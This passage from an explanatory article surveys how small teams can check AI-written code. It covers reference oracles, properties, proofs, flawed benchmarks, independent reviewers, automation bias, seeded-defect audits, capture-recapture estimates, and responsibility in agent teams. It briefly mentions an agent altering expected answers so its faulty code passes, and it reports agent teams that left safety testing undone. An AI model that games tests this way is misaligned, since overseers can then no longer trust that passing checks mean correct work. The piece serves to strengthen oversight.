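Human-written examples are the most direct source, because the answer comes from someone who knows what the code is for. In the shipping case, eight examples cover every combination of the three conditions, but they would still miss details such as an order of exactly 50 euros unless the shop happened to choose that amount. Most software has far too many combinations to list.

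An older implementation can supply expected results for any number of test inputs without extra work. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, used this method on small programs that had to be moved to newer versions of Python, Node.js or SQLite. The old program, running on the old version, supplied the expected results. Such a move can change results without causing an error. In newer versions of Python, for example, the built-in `sum()` function is more accurate, so its totals may no longer match those in a stored ledger.

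Even with the right answers, the researchers accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs when they checked only typical inputs. Adding a single input, which they had written after reading the official note about the change, lowered this to 6.5%. These repairs combined ready-made fragments. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input reduced wrong acceptances from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna, which made fewer but subtler mistakes.

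Chen and colleagues also had four models suggest test inputs, and tried each model's inputs on every model's repairs. On the 21 tasks where all four had supplied usable inputs, an average of 16.1% of a model's wrong repairs passed on its own inputs, compared with 18.7% on another model's inputs. The strongest model's inputs caught the most wrong repairs, whichever model had written the repair. The researchers had not planned this small analysis in advance, but it counts against the idea that a model's tests always miss its own errors. It also fits the results of Konstantinou and colleagues. The models chose only the inputs, so misreading a task could not make the expected results wrong.

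If the old program is wrong, or does something the team no longer wants, the comparison rejects correct code and accepts code that repeats the old behavior. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) notes the same danger for studies that use a reference solution to decide which programs are faulty.

#### Properties and static rules

A *property* is a statement that must be true of every input, and a property-based testing tool generates many inputs to look for one that makes it false. The shop could state that no order to a foreign address ships free. The tool would soon generate a member's order to a foreign address and expose the defect, without anyone having to work out the correct shipping charge for each order.

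A property helps only if the defect violates it. The shop could also require that if an order ships free, any larger order does too, but the correct function and the faulty one both satisfy this. A function that never granted free shipping would satisfy both properties, so the shop would still need a few examples of orders that should ship free.

Static rules apply to the text of the code, so they need no inputs. They can forbid a dangerous command or stop one part of a program from calling another directly. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes a project-management system whose AI-written code had to pass 28 automatic checks, one of which applied 188 such rules. These checks give the same result every time, and they catch design violations that ordinary tests would miss. But general rules about code can't determine requirements specific to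 a program, such as who should pay for shipping at the shop.

#### Machine-checked proofs

A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Because it rejects faulty proofs no matter who wrote them, the model that wrote the code can also write the proof. A proof also covers every input, unlike a test suite.

The proof is still only as good as the statement it proves. The shop's rule and the producer's misreading look like this in logical notation, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and":

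- The shop's rule: ships free ⇔ (member ∨ total ≥ 50) ∧ domestic
- The misreading: ships free ⇔ member ∨ (total ≥ 50 ∧ domestic)

The faulty function satisfies the producer's misreading of the shop's sentence. If the producer also translates that sentence into logic, it can repeat the misreading and then write a valid proof that its code meets the wrong specification.

### When the specification or the tests are wrong

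The main objection to relying on outside checks is that someone has to write the specification, and if the same model writes it, the shared error just moves into the specification. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* that having a model translate English into formal logic "only relocates the trust problem".

In one example, a function has to return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 formal specifications for it. Five were correct, but eight shared the mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position existed, so a vote would have chosen the mistaken version. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is position 1 (counting from 0), but the mistaken specification would also have accepted −1 from a buggy program that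 stops searching too early.

Tests written by humans can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems, which OpenAI selected after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem and found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, so they rejected many correct solutions. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

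These are the problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500-problem benchmark was flawed. The tests came from the original projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change. Being independent of the AI models did not make the tests accurate for checking other solutions.

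OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the benchmark's tests accepted incomplete work. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI's AI-assisted review had found.

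Even a low error rate in the tests can cause many false alarms, because one bad test is enough to block a change. In the experiment by Sion and April, only 0.7% of the tests from the two-stage verifier were wrong, mostly because they required behaviour that the specification had left open. Yet the full set of tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. The original count was 14, because the researchers' software could not run some of the tests and recorded them as failures. In one run the builder left its code unchanged and correctly explained what was wrong with the test run.

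### Comparing specifications and implementations

One reply to the objection is to write the specification twice, in ways that make it hard to repeat the same mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues collect several attempts at a formal specification, cut them into fragments, and use the fragments to build two small languages that structure the same statement differently. The model writes the specification afresh in each language. The system accepts the two versions only if a solver, a program that settles logical questions, proves them equivalent.

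The researchers compared this method with direct generation, voting, and translating a specification back again. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best of these alternatives on short tasks and 42.9% higher on contest problems. On the contest problems, accepted specifications that allowed all correct outputs rejected 96.2% of buggy programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative. The gain depended on forcing the two languages to differ in structure, since using two languages was not enough by itself.

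This is good evidence that the method reduces mistakes in translation. Like semantic triangulation, it protects less against misreadings of the original sentence, because the model can repeat the same misreading in both languages. If the model reads the sentence differently the second time, the disagreement reveals the ambiguity, as it did in one of the researchers' case studies.

Another reply is to treat disagreement between programs as a sign that the specification is ambiguous, as in the earlier case of five agents writing the shipping function. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, recommends testing a specification by giving it to two engineers or two models and comparing how their programs behave.

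Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, applied a similar idea to 186 tasks that ask an agent to write a whole program from a description. AI reviewers examined failed tests to decide whether the program had broken a stated requirement or the test had required something the description left open. Another agent then repaired the faulty tasks. In a final audit of 744 attempts, Claude Opus 5 attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 attempts (3.9%). Claude Opus 5 had also made a quarter of the 744 attempts.

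Both methods have limits. Ding and colleagues looked at failed tests, which can reveal that a test is too strict but not that it accepts wrong programs. A difference between two programs may come from an ordinary bug rather than an ambiguous specification, and the dispute over the Knight–Leveson specification shows how hard it can be to tell which.

Eventually, then, a person who knows what the software is for has to do some of the checking. Chen and Cheng have machines compare the program, the tests and the specification with one another, but leave people to judge whether the specification fits the real world. The objection is right that outside checks don't remove the need for trust, but they can make the remaining judgement much easier. Monperrus generated an entire coding agent from a 926-word specification, which he estimates an engineer can read in under five minutes. An error in the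 specification would affect every program generated from it, but a reader has a fair chance of finding it there.

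## How a small team can keep its checks independent

A team can set up many checks and still have little independence among them. source·shift's undated blog post *We Ran a 3-Source Bug Hunt* is a software team's account of auditing its own backend. Claude Opus read the code closely, five Claude Sonnet agents searched it in parallel, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it separately. Four more Sonnet agents then acted as validators. They cut 72 findings to 44, downgraded all five that had the top severity rating, and agreed on every disputed bug. The team was about to act on the result when it noticed that the validators came from the same model family as most of the bug finders.

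The team could still trust facts that anyone can confirm by opening the file. For example, one agent had reported that an outdated background process was still running, and cited the line that defines it. The validators replied that the program starts the process only if a certain setting is on, and that the setting is off by default. The team also gave some credit to patterns that all three searches had found, such as ten places where the program sent raw error messages to users.

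The team could not trust the severity ratings, because four related models would probably share any tendency to judge too harshly or too leniently. For example, the validators had rated a risky way of building database queries as poor practice but not an urgent security hole, which may have been correct. The team made the fixes that all three searches supported and left the disputed ratings to people.

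The post mainly recommends using validators from several model families. Its evidence for this is weak, because the very low agreement score it attributes to judges from one family comes from a study of nine judges from several developers. An easier remedy is to replace some ratings with facts. For example, the danger of a database query depends largely on whether outsiders can control the text that goes into it, and someone who knows the system can write down the answer for every validator to use.

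### What to pay for first

Two to five people can't inspect everything, so the order in which they spend money and attention matters. A sensible order is:

1. A person writes the key examples, or at least approves them.
2. Automatic checks run on every change.
3. One strong AI reviewer, from a different family than the producer, examines the change in a fresh session.
4. A person reads the high-stakes changes before seeing the AI reviewer's verdict.

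Real Python's *How to Review AI-Generated Python Code Efficiently* recommends a similar sequence: find out what the code should do, run automatic checks, then read selectively.

#### Key examples

Examples come first because the other checks need them. Tests require expected answers, and a reviewer without a written rule has to guess it.

It is safer for a team to write its own examples than to approve a model's. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are machine-checkable statements about a function's output. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases. If 20% of a model's assertions were wrong, about 15% of those approved at these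 rates would still be wrong. Explanations of the assertions did not help overall, and poor ones made the programmers less accurate but more confident.

In one of the paper's examples, a function has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The AI-written assertion mistakenly compares only numbers with different values, so it would reject a correct program on a list that contains 2 twice.

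Concrete examples may be easier to judge than general assertions. Most people at the shop could say whether a member abroad with a 20-euro basket should pay for shipping. They can still be tempted to approve whatever looks plausible, but a team can avoid this by having a model propose the inputs and a person fill in the answers.

#### Automatic checks

Automatic checks come next because they cost almost nothing to run and can reject a change before anyone reads it. The Real Python guide uses four free tools. Ruff checks for common mistakes, mypy for inconsistent data types, and Bandit for insecure patterns, while pytest runs the tests.

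These tools also find problems that AI reviewers overlook. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared models with a static analyser made by the security company Snyk. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injections the analyser reported, but none of the insecure connections and only 8% of the missing resource limits. Snyk used its own product's findings as the answer key, so the comparison can't show what the analyser missed.

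#### One strong reviewer

The AI reviewer's job is to catch defects that the tests missed. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how well three Claude models did this on 90 AI-written patches to Django, a framework for building websites. All of the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

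Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, even at higher effort settings. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort. Across all settings, the models rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, or 9%. The acceptance rates for wrong patches may overstate the models' errors, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked.

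The 270 Opus reviews cost $23.30, or less than nine cents each, so a team has little reason to save money with a weak model or a low effort setting. A larger panel of similar models is a poorer use of the money, because Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

The evidence for choosing a reviewer from another model family is mixed, since Song's review pairs and the experiment by Sion and April supported opposite conclusions. Choosing another family is still a reasonable default until the team has measured which reviewer catches the producer's mistakes.

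#### Human reading

Human attention is the scarcest resource. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviewers' comments in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46% on other changes.

A team should therefore decide in advance which changes a person must read. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that review effort should match the risk of each part of a change, because a model's code looks equally sound whether the task was easy or the model was guessing. The design proposal was developed with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 more, but its benefits are untested. High-stakes changes would usually include those affecting payments, access rights or data deletion. Any edit to the key examples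 should also count as high-stakes, because an agent that can change the expected answers can make its own faulty code pass.

The person also needs an easy way to check the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises five experiments in which people examined AI advice more carefully when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. For a change to the shipping function, a button that runs the function on any order would help more than a long explanation of the code.

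### How an AI verdict affects human reviewers

People often accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called *automation bias*. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They offered helpful strategies for the other serious problems they described, but not for this one.

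*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested the effect on 29 professional developers, who reviewed small programs with planted issues. Some worked without AI, and others started from a review by GPT-4. The AI reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average, but the developers' final reviews identified a median of 50% with or without them, and starting from an AI review saved no time. Developers who had seen an AI review mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked without one.

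The AI review did not make the developers worse at finding planted issues, but it seems to have replaced some of their own searching. If a person and a model search independently, and the person finds 50% of issues and the model 42%, together they should find about 71%. The researchers therefore recommend using the AI review only after a manual inspection. They did not test that order, the groups were small, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

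*First Come First Served* (2022) describes a more reassuring experiment, in which reviewers who saw an existing comment about one bug did not overlook bugs of other types. A single comment probably narrows attention less than a complete review, which can make it seem that someone has already examined everything.

Medical studies measure more directly what happens when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study of only nine readers, in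 which false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced ones called a scan normal. Experience appears to help, but a team can't assume it is enough.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer seems to limit the harm when the AI is wrong while preserving much of the benefit when it is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gave their own answer first. After they saw the AI's, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. These losses are much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, but the studies used different images, readers and AI systems, so the order of viewing may not explain the difference. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites more direct evidence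 that making people work on a task before seeing the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, although it takes more effort.

The evidence for code is still limited. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias in the review of AI-written changes among the subjects that still need controlled studies. Even so, the precaution takes little effort. The human reviewer can write down a verdict and any concerns before opening the AI review, then look for anything missing from either.

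### Measuring shared misses with seeded defects

A team can measure how often its validators miss the same defects by planting known ones, called *seeded defects*. Suppose it makes 40 copies of its code, each with one seeded defect, and has reviewers A and B examine them all separately:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| A misses | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 32 | 8 | 40 |

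If the misses were independent, A and B would both be expected to miss 10 × 8 / 40 = 2 defects, but they both miss 6. The shares are 25% for A, 20% for B and 15% for both, so the error correlation is

(0.15 − 0.25 × 0.20) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.58.

A catches 75% of all seeded defects, but only 2 of the 8 that B misses. Adding A to B therefore reduces the number of missed defects only from 8 to 6. A test suite that catches just half of all defects, but independently of B, would reduce it to 4 on average.

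The result depends on the quality of the seeded defects. A team can make realistic ones by reverting its own past bug fixes. It should also include defects that reached users after a review, although few organisations in the LeadDev survey track these. A model that plants defects should not also be a validator, because it may choose mistakes that it easily recognises.

Each copy should contain only one defect, because models tend to stop after finding a few. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities in C files with one each, but only 46% in files with nine. Comments must not reveal the defect, as the docstrings in Zietsman's *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) did at first. The team should also mix in unaltered code to measure false alarms.

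A reviewer should get credit only for naming the seeded defect, not for rejecting the code for some other reason. If a model does the scoring, the team needs to test the scorer too. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested its scorer on a mix of real and invented findings. The scorer rejected all 12 invented findings and kept 11 of the 12 real ones.

At the prices Shen and colleagues paid for Opus, having two reviewers examine 40 seeds would cost about $7. Most of the expense is the time people spend preparing the seeds. The team can reuse them whenever a model or prompt changes, as long as no model under test has seen the answers.

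### What a small sample can show

Forty seeds are enough to detect a strong correlation. If A and B missed 10 and 8 defects independently, they would have six or more in common only about once in 800 audits. However, 40 seeds don't give a precise joint-miss rate. The estimate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 29%.

A team can easily overrate a result of no joint misses. If the true joint-miss rate is *q*, the chance of seeing none among *n* independent seeds is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on *q* of roughly 3/n. With 40 seeds the limit is 7.5%, which is higher than the 5% expected if A and B erred independently, so the team can't even conclude that its reviewers do as well as independent ones. It would need about 300 seeds without a joint miss to lower the limit to 1%.

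Running the same seeds again does not solve this problem. Kwon had several review methods examine eight cases three times each. A method with two passes found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. This difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if all the runs were independent (p = 0.017). But repeated runs of a method on the same case usually agreed, with all three giving the same result in 21 of the 32 combinations of case and method.

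The two-pass method did better on five cases, worse on none and equally well on three. If the methods were equally good, the chance that all five differences would favour the same method is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25%, so the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. If a sixth case had also favoured the two-pass method, that chance would have been about 3%. Kwon concludes that the experiment needed 12 to 25 cases, not more repetitions.

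The 3/n limit requires independent observations for the same reason. Kwon found no errors in 178 of the pipeline's claims, which would give a limit of 1.7% (the paper prints 2.1%). But Kwon declines to treat the figure as a real upper limit because the claims were not independent. The limit also applies only to defects like the seeded ones, so an audit seeded with arithmetic slips shows little about how often two reviewers both misread a requirement.

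### Estimating how many defects remain

In an ordinary review, nobody knows how many defects there are, but a team can estimate the number from how much two reviewers' findings overlap. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Researchers at Bell Labs first applied the idea to inspections of software requirements and designs.

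Suppose reviewer A finds 20 defects, reviewer B finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. B has found 12 of A's 20, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all defects, then B's 15 findings imply a total of 25. In general,

estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / findings in common = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different defects, so about two remain. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 24.8.

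*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains that the basic capture-recapture formula assumes that reviewers find defects independently and that all defects are equally easy to detect. If some defects are easier to detect, both reviewers will tend to find those. Reviewers from one model family may also share blind spots. In both cases, their findings overlap more than they would under independence, and the estimate of total defects is too low.

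In the seeded audit, A caught 30 defects, B caught 32, and 28 of these were the same, so the formula estimates a total of 30 × 32 / 28 = 34.3. Together they found 34 of the 40 defects and missed six, but the estimate implies that they missed almost none. If two reviewers were identical, the formula would always estimate that no defects remained, however many they had missed.

False findings can instead make the estimate too high, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. If five of A's 20 findings are false and B reported none of them, removing them lowers the estimate from 25 to 15 × 15 / 12, or about 19. A team should therefore confirm findings before counting them, particularly with AI reviewers that raise many false alarms.

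Researchers disagree about whether capture-recapture works with only two reviewers. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. El Emam and Laitenberger used simulations to test a less demanding use of the estimate, deciding whether to inspect the code again. They found that the version with the small-sample correction led to better decisions than never repeating an inspection.

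For AI reviewers, a high estimate based on confirmed findings is a good reason to inspect the code again, but a low one doesn't justify stopping, because shared blind spots alone may have produced it.

### Making one agent responsible for the whole

Even good reviewers can miss a problem if each assumes that someone else will deal with it. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found it among AI agents. The study compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

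In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

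Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. This is not conclusive evidence that the behaviours caused the gap, because another Claude model identified them from transcripts and knew each program's final result. The behaviours also explained less of the gap on a second task, recommending news articles.

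Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to test the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety and fix any problem, wherever it arose, did not reliably help either. Giving this responsibility to one coder, who could change any file, worked better. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points, although the benefit was uneven across models. Combining a responsible coder with a written statement of the safety requirements was the most reliable arrangement, and raised the share by 32 points.

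For a small team, the most useful result is the contrast between making everyone responsible and making one agent responsible. A reviewer who approves one part of a program can reasonably assume that someone else will test the whole, and adding reviewers strengthens that assumption. The experiment used only Claude models and tested a conflict between goals, not ordinary bugs, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. But with little effort, the team can name one person or agent for each release to run the complete program against the key examples, with the authority to change or block any part of it.
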